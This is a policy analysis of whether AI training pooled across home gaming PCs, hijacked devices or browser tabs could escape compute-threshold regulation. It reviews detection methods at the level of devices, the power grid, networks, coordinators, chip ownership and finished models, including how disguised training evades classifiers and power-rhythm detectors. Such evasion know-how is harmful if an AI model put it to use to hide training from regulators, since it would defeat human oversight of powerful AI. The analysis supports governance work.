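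It is much less clear that such a pool would work. Pluralis-8B's slowest stage was the last part of the model. Pluralis chose not to add machines there because the extra copies would have been more likely to drift apart, and Avraham and colleagues judged that slower learning would outweigh the gain in speed. They were worried about going beyond 16 copies. A pool 130 times as large could spread a bigger model over more stages, but it would still need many more copies of each stage, or far faster machines.

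Pluralis ran a further test in September 2026, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 62.4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, the training compute was 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a sixth of the compute of Pluralis-8B.

### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is closer to what most people would picture as training on home computers. People install the program on their gaming PCs, which together train one language model. On 2 December 2026, the project had 8 contributors in 3 countries and had processed 15.64 billion tokens. Its training loss, the usual measure of prediction error, was 4.8455. By then, a rush of users had crashed its server.

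The size of the model is slightly uncertain. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, the page from which participants download the starting parameters, gives about 502 million parameters in one place and 657,787,392 in another. The download is about 1 gigabyte at 2 bytes per parameter, which supports the smaller number, but the dimensions listed on the page give exactly the larger one. The same design would have about 502 million parameters with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of the listed 151,669, so the smaller number and the file size may predate a change of vocabulary.

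The choice makes little difference to the compute:

6 × 5.02 × 10⁸ × 1.564 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

6 × 6.58 × 10⁸ × 1.564 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

CrowdGPT's training so far has used an estimated 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 200,000 times as high. One H100 running at half its peak speed could do the same training in a day and a half at most.

The model has also learned little given the work put into it. If CrowdGPT measures loss in the standard way, 4.85 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 127 equally likely tokens. Node0's final loss of 2.75 corresponds to about 16. The comparison is loose because Node0 was more than ten times as large and used different text and a different vocabulary, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the contributed work may be doing little to improve the model.

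| Run | Parameters | Participants | Training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT, 2021 | 17 million | 40 people with 91 devices | Not published | – |
| Node0, 2025 | 7.5 billion | 303 people | 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6,200 |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 outside machines, plus Pluralis's own | 3.08 × 10²² FLOP | 325 |
| CrowdGPT, to 2 December 2026 | 0.5–0.66 billion | 8 contributors | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 200,000 |

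The sahajBERT row has no estimate because the usual formula would give far too low a figure for a model that reuses its parameters.

The table shows no steady growth in home training. The largest run also has the strictest hardware requirements and the most help from its organiser. The run that most resembles a group of friends with gaming PCs is tiny. CrowdGPT is new, and a few thousand more users would change its numbers considerably, but its server has already failed under a rush of users.

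Home computers may be more useful for running models than for training them from scratch. The companies in the Tom's Hardware article *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* are pitching inference, which means running finished models, and have yet to prove that it pays. Inference is also a large part of reinforcement learning. Pluralis says generating a model's attempts at problems often takes more than 90% of the time in a reinforcement learning run.

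### What a browser tab adds

Participants in all the projects above had to install software. Training in a browser tab has the same problems as training on a home computer, plus several others.

A browser tab can use the computer's graphics processor, so browser computing need not be limited to the ordinary processors that cryptojackers relied on. *Moving Deep Learning into Web Browser* (2019) describes two ways to do this, WebGL, which is mainly for drawing 3D images, and the faster WebGPU. At the time, WebGPU was available only in a preview version of Apple's Safari, but the major browsers have since adopted it. The benefit still depends on the visitor's graphics processor, and most visitors do not have one as powerful as an RTX 5090.

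Published experiments in browser training have used very small models. In *JSDoop and TensorFlow.js*, Morell, Camero and Alba (2019) used volunteers' browsers to train a small text-prediction network, and they report that the method was accurate and scaled well. The largest model in the published work appears to be the 11-million-parameter image classifier in *DistML.js*, by Hidaka, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024). It had about a sixtieth as many parameters as CrowdGPT's model and fewer than sahajBERT.

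Hidaka and colleagues ran it in the browsers of up to 16 iPhones on one wireless network. Sixteen phones processed images only 2.4 times as fast as one phone. Each step took 19 seconds, and the phones spent 1.8 seconds of that computing. Most of the remaining time went to moving data, since each phone exchanged 90 megabytes with the server at every step.

The shared network was the bottleneck, and a server with a faster connection would have helped. But at 60 megabits a second, Epoch AI's figure for a home connection, a phone would still need six seconds to upload its half of that data, more than three times as long as it spent computing. The experiment also synchronised after every step, which the low-communication methods used by INTELLECT-1 avoid.

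Hidaka and colleagues put the computation for the model's prediction on one image at 7.4 × 10⁷ FLOP, and training takes about three times as much computation as prediction. The 16 phones processed 1,024 images every 19 seconds, so their combined speed was roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, they would have needed more than a century to do the training that CrowdGPT's eight contributors have done. Even without communication delays, they would have needed over a decade.

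Even at this size, the phones became unstable when they processed 128 images at a time, which Hidaka and colleagues attribute to limits on the graphics memory available to a browser. CrowdGPT's model, at 16 bytes per parameter, needs roughly 8 to 10 gigabytes of memory for training. A decent gaming card has that much, but a browser tab on an ordinary visitor's phone or laptop could not be relied on to have nearly as much.

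Short visits make training in a browser harder. On the parked domains that Eskandari and colleagues studied, the average visitor would have left after one of those 19-second steps. Uploading a full set of changes for CrowdGPT's model, at 2 bytes per parameter and 60 megabits a second, would take two to three minutes, about as long as visitors spent on a typical mining site in 2018. Compression could greatly shorten the upload, but the browser would also have to download the current model and do some useful training before the visitor closed the tab.

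Splitting the model among visitors would reduce how much each had to download, but it would also make them depend on one another. Pluralis-8B shows that this arrangement is poorly suited to brief visits. A machine that joined spent 400 steps bringing its parameters up to date and another 100 warming up before the system counted its work, which took about seven hours at roughly 50 seconds a step. Pluralis could have set a shorter period, but it chose this one to stop machines with outdated parameters from damaging the model.

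Browsers may be able to train models with more than 11 million parameters. Few people have tried, and those who did were mostly testing software on small problems. A determined team using WebGPU on desktop computers could surely beat 16 iPhones by a wide margin. But the team could not make visitors keep the page open, and anyone able to install a program or browser extension would have little reason to rely on a browser tab.

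### Whether such a pool needs publicity and a coordinator

Each of these projects recruited in public. Diskin and colleagues appealed to Bengali speakers who stood to benefit from the model, and they say the best way to find volunteers is an open question. Pluralis publishes a live dashboard showing how many machines are taking part and roughly where they are. During the Pluralis-8B run, people tried to join from 612 internet addresses, more than Pluralis could use, and it admitted 208 of them. Interest was still far smaller than in Folding@home, which attracted a million devices in 2020.

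Public recruitment looks like a practical choice more than a technical requirement. The training software works the same way however an owner came to install it, so a company that already has software on millions of PCs could approach its own customers. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a similar plan to use the graphics cards of idle gaming PCs, possibly in return for rewards. A patent may never lead to a product, and a scheme on that scale would probably not stay secret. But only the company would know how much computing it had gathered and for which model, which is what a regulator would need to know.

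A small group without such customers has more need of publicity, because it needs owners of powerful graphics cards to leave them running for days. CrowdGPT's numbers suggest that friends can supply a few. Hijacking can supply millions of devices, but the phones and TV boxes in the proxy networks don't have powerful graphics cards.

The coordinator is a more integral part of the system. One Pluralis server controlled which machines could join, assigned each to a part of the model, and issued credentials that the machines had to renew. Pluralis's own machines did all the averaging of parameters. Avraham and colleagues nonetheless write that no single entity owns or orchestrates their cluster. Pluralis also held the complete model during this run, because it ran machines in every stage and saved copies of the parameters throughout, although the paper says that no single party ever does.

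Avraham and colleagues say that the machines doing the training are enough by themselves, and that the other services make it easier to coordinate and to admit strangers safely. For coordination, the Bengali project needed even less, just a few "backbone" machines that helped newcomers join and stored copies of the model. These could be cheap servers without graphics chips, and only one had to be available at a time. So a regulator shouldn't expect the coordinator to look like a company with an office, or to draw much power.

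Something still has to direct a new machine to the others and identify the current version of the model, and someone has to choose the model and the training text. I would be surprised if a pool of unreliable home computers could do entirely without this coordination.

Pluralis's September 2026 test supports the same conclusion. Pluralis says it stopped passing the layers' outputs through central machines but added a store of information that the participants use to coordinate.

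## What detection would need to cover

Authorities looking for AI training on home computers could also look for evidence outside those computers. A training run needs a network, a coordinator, purchased chips and people who know about it, and a successful run produces a model. Different people could find evidence from each of these sources, and some searches would intrude on everyone else's privacy much more than others.

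*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI chips on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". It mostly assumes the chips are accelerators in datacentres, so several methods look less ready when the devices are in people's homes.

| Place | Who could look | What they would see | Readiness | Privacy cost |
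|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Owner, security company, chip maker | A processor working in a way typical of training | Detectors work in tests; counting operations on the chip needs research | High if compulsory |
| Electricity supply | Electricity company | A large, steady load | Usable for clusters, not for single PCs | High for homes |
| Network | Internet provider, cloud company | Many machines exchanging data with the same addresses | Researchers find botnets this way; unproven for training | High if it covers everyone |
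| Coordinator | Anyone whose machine joins, hosting company | How machines join and where they send results | Usable now | Low, unless investigators take its records |
| Sale and ownership | Manufacturer, seller, customs | Who bought how many chips | Near-term for accelerators, much harder for gaming cards | Low for companies, high for households |
| Staff and money | Employee, cloud company, bank | Knowledge of the run, rental bills, payments | Partly usable now | Moderate |
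| Finished model | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | Its size and abilities | Rough estimates only | Almost none |

### What a processor is doing

The most direct method is to check each processor's activity. Programs called workload classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, where nobody was hiding anything. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate evasion.

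Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia's graphics chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, none of which reveals the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, including two gaming cards and a laptop chip. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Disguised training was harder to catch. The classifier caught between 43% and 87% of it when the person designing the disguise knew how the classifier worked and the disguise was new to the classifier.

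The results hold only if the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need tamper-resistant hardware to supply and sign the readings, which most existing PCs lack. The test is also weak evidence about ordinary home use. Its other jobs included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video processing, but Rahman and Tajdari do not mention video games, which are probably the most common reason for a home graphics card to be busy for hours.

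Antivirus companies could add a training detector to software that people already run by choice. This would help owners whose computers had been hijacked, and they would give up little privacy if the results stayed on the computer. It would not help a regulator find owners who had agreed to take part, because they could switch the detector off.

A meter on the chip that counted operations would fit the compute thresholds better than a classifier, which only identifies the type of work. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering. In one proposed design, thousands of tiny circuits would each deduct the chip's work from an allowance, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Only new chips would have the meter, so it would not cover the gaming cards already in people's homes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*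 rates on-chip metering as still requiring research because nobody has a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

### What the electricity company could see

Electricity companies already measure every customer's use. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines what they could learn about clusters of 16 H100s, the smallest that would have to be registered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With cooling, such a cluster would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes. Parshall concludes that nobody could run one on a household supply, so it would have to be at a commercial or industrial site.

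Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use that much electricity on average, and most of them use far less at night, whereas AI training runs around the clock. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load. Inspectors would still have to visit some sites where the meter data was inconclusive. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes.

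BC Hydro, an electricity company in British Columbia, has done something similar. It compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the amounts on customers' meters, and used the difference to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the cluster of H100s. BC Hydro cut the thefts by more than 80%.

None of this would reveal a pool of home computers, because each one would add too little to its home's electricity use.

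Sacramento's electricity company searched homes' electricity usage for more than a decade and gave police looking for cannabis growers more than 33,000 tips about "high" usage, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the company's analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high usage. In 2014 the company treated 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month as suspicious, an average of 9.6 kilowatts, and it steadily lowered that threshold. Parshall gives the lowered threshold as 3.8 kilowatts, about three times what an average American home uses.

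Parshall cites Sacramento as evidence that electricity companies can find small hidden loads. But a California court had already ended the Sacramento programme in 2025, ruling that it violated a state privacy law, according to EFF, which represented three of the people who brought the case. The programme is therefore a poor precedent for searching homes. Parshall notes that US law protects business premises less strictly than homes.

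A faster meter can also show what kind of work a cluster is doing. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this pattern to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They acknowledge that other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm.

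In small-scale tests, only one way of hiding the rhythm worked, and it nearly doubled the compute needed at best and more than tripled it at worst. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a full day of monitoring would still catch at least 87% of the disguised runs. This is useful for inspecting a datacentre that the authorities already know about, but a PC with a single graphics card has no other chips to exchange results with every second. The method also needs at least two readings a second, whereas smart meters typically record usage every 15 minutes or every hour.

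### A billion devices or a few coordinators

Checking every device would produce far too many false alarms because devices secretly training a model would be rare, just as miner detectors struggle when few websites mine. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government checked a billion consumer devices, 100,000 of which were secretly training a model. A detector that caught all 100,000 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 10 million false alarms, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating them all would take more than 800 people working full-time for a year.

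That is the result of a single check, which the government would presumably want to repeat. At the 3.06% error rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the detector would raise more than 30 million false alarms. For even half of the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one device in 10,000.

Suppose instead that investigators had a list of 1,000 suspicious servers, ten of which were coordinating training. With the same 1% error rate, they would get about ten false alarms along with the ten correct ones, few enough to check by hand.

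The comparison is somewhat unfair, because somebody would first have to pick those 1,000 servers out of the millions on the internet. One way to do that is to look for groups of devices that start contacting the same server, as Lumen does with botnets. Combining the two kinds of evidence would also help, since thousands of flagged devices contacting one unfamiliar server are much more suspicious than thousands with nothing in common. Online games produce the same pattern, so investigators would have to rule out many legitimate services.

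Internet providers are in the best position to see such groups. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests asking them to look for data transfers that might indicate distributed training, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. He presents this as an untested idea and concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the providers' checks. The volume of data alone would be weak evidence, because the devices in the Bengali project used about as much as high-quality video streaming. Providers would also have to compare the addresses that each household contacts, and those records reveal a great deal about people's private lives.

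Cloud companies face a narrower problem because they know which customers rent their machines. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a training run split among several companies. But each company sees only its own part, so they would have to share information. Kryś and colleagues say that work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring is not keeping pace with the risk.

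Coordinators are easier to study, because participants' machines have to be able to reach them. Epoch AI found the main public training networks without any legal powers and estimated the speed of the largest, though its figure was probably too high. The operators of those networks wanted people to find them, which the operator of a secret pool would not, but researchers found the servers behind browser miners without their operators' help.

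Finding a coordinator might not be enough to stop the run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish between a server that combines the machines' results and an organisation that assigns work to the machines and tracks them. If the machines did both jobs among themselves, investigators would have no single server to shut down, which the paper calls the "no off-switch" problem. No training run had done this by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for it.

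Watching coordinators is also the least intrusive of these options, because investigators examine a few servers rather than people's homes. It becomes more intrusive if they take a server's records, which might list everyone whose computer took part, including people who didn't know it had.

### Who has the chips

A government that cannot see a training run may still know who owns enough chips to carry one out. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners have the remaining 3.4 million or so. The buildings Epoch AI had located house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

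Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips will become impractical first as the compute needed to break an agreement falls. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to search. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

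They exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, as most proposals in this field do. A home computer is far smaller than any site they consider, so searching for physical sites would be of little use against a pool of home computers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both a registry of AI chips and software that checks each chip's location as near-term. To check a location, a known server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. One estimate puts the cost of doing this with several dozen servers around the world at under $1 million over several years. The paper notes that H100s already contain secure hardware that could support this.

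A registry of gaming cards would be much harder to run. It would have to list ordinary people's computers and follow the cards through second-hand sales. Like a location tracker, it would not show who was using a card.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, also proposes monitoring the black market. Inspectors would watch smugglers, repair businesses and informal resellers for chips on their way to unregistered clusters. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* finds that small unregistered clusters could undermine compute thresholds, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and memory limits. It covers hardware that a developer has bought, not hijacked browsers, which an operator uses without buying any chips.

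### Who knows about the run

Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that any of them might report a serious violation. People who work for suppliers or at an undeclared datacentre might also report one. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might have trouble recruiting them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

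*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives another reason to expect whistleblowers. Countries would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and some of those people would work in the industry. The paper also suggests interviewing staff, mainly to spot-check what governments report.

Whistleblowing is a much weaker safeguard against a small group. In a hijacked pool, the owners don't know their devices are being used, so only the few people running the pool could report it. A public volunteer project has more people who could report it, but it has usually already disclosed what it is doing.

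Payment records can provide evidence when participants rent their hardware, as many in Pluralis-8B probably did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now and customer identity checks as near-term. Cryptocurrency payments to participants, as in Covenant-72B, may reveal less, and a hijacker doesn't pay the device owners.

Financial evidence has received relatively little attention. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and five protect whistleblowers, but only two include financial intelligence.

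### What the finished model could reveal

Anyone can test a published model and compare it with models whose training compute is known, as Epoch AI did with INTELLECT-1. An investigator could work backward from such a comparison to estimate the compute used to train an unexplained model.

The estimate would be very rough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The two ends of that range differ 20-fold after one year and 400-fold after two. The model's test scores also would not show whether its developer had trained it in a datacentre or in people's homes.

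A cooperative developer could provide better evidence by saving copies of the model during training. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and check that the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as needing more research, and it would not help against someone who denied that the run had happened.

Examining a finished model comes too late to prevent its training. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove to other countries that every copy has been deleted. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

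### Whether compute thresholds will keep working

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (autumn 2024) that compute thresholds were already weakening for reasons unrelated to where training happens. In his account, computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small developers as well as large ones. Governments can raise the threshold, but models also become more efficient, so the higher threshold soon misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover. He says models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. Models that reason for longer before answering weaken the thresholds further, since the thresholds don't count that computation.

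Ball expected distributed training to add to the problem. He thought progress was likely because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers all stood to gain from it. The most extreme possibility he mentioned was training on millions of personal devices, in the style of Folding@home. He considered this unlikely, and that judgment still looks right two years later.

Ball also warned that strict controls could push AI development out of sight, as the "War on Drugs" did with drugs. So far, home training projects advertise for participants, and at current thresholds they have no legal reason to hide. His warning applies better to the draft treaty, under which a run the size of Pluralis-8B would need monitoring.

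Transformer argued in 2025 that distributed training was not yet a serious problem for governments. Governments could track big companies' chip purchases even if the chips went to many sites, and cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of computing power. If those companies shared information through a government programme, they could spot a customer who had split a training run among them. Anyone secretly building many smaller datacentres would also have to lay a lot of fibre-optic cable to connect them, and that construction would be conspicuous.

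The point about cable is weaker now that Google and Covenant AI have trained models over fairly slow connections. But those models are far smaller than frontier models, and the points about chip purchases and cloud customers still hold. Transformer itself warned that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, because the chips need to communicate less.

Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to remain useful. They write that governments may not need to restrict decentralised training if the models it produces stay well behind the frontier and society develops good enough defences. They see possible benefits too, such as letting people contribute private data to training without handing it over.

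Barnett has a more demanding goal. He wants governments to be able to stop the training of catastrophically dangerous models everywhere, so even a few undetected runs could matter. Among other measures, he suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. In the low-communication methods behind INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, each participant holds the whole model, so this would also limit the model's size. If that were not enough, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but Barnett acknowledges that tracking chips would then become harder and more intrusive.

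This approach does not extend to home computers. Barnett writes that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute-based governance would probably be infeasible. His efficiency figures suggest how quickly even a modest pool of home computers could become more capable. Pluralis-8B used 1/325 of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell 3-fold a year, then in a little over five years a run of that size could match a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 17 months.

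This assumes that every improvement would work equally well on home computers, which is doubtful. By then, the model would also be well behind the frontier. That would reassure a government worried about competition, but not one worried about what the model could do.

### Whether control would have to reach every computer

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls Milton Mueller's objection the strongest sceptical position in the literature. In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller argues that AI is something computers, networks, data and software do together, and have done in simpler forms since the 1950s, rather than a separate technology that governments can regulate on its own. After examining five proposals for governing AI, he concludes that they would require control over all four components, or "total control of distributed computing".

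Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), an earlier version, argues that such control would restrict free expression, competition and people's freedom to experiment with new uses of computing. It might also fail, because states compete with each other and none has authority over the whole system.

Supporters of compute governance reply that they need to control only a small and conspicuous part of the world's computing. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that training advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or use unnoticed and very few companies can make. A government can therefore regulate frontier training without inspecting every laptop, much as current laws try to do. GovAI adds that governments should not necessarily govern AI through compute just because they can.

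This works well as long as dangerous models need that many chips, but not for home computers, because they are everywhere and people use them heavily for many reasons. A government that wanted to rule out training on them would need something close to the control Mueller describes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if distributed training keeps growing, even frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

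Mueller would instead regulate particular uses of AI, so it would not matter where someone trained the model. A rule against using AI for fraud, for example, would apply equally to a model trained in a datacentre and one trained on a thousand gaming PCs. But the authorities would usually act only after someone had used the model, which is too late for the disasters that Barnett wants to prevent. Still, the models that people have trained on home computers so far are much weaker than those anyone can download, and searching a billion private devices for more of them would be highly disproportionate.
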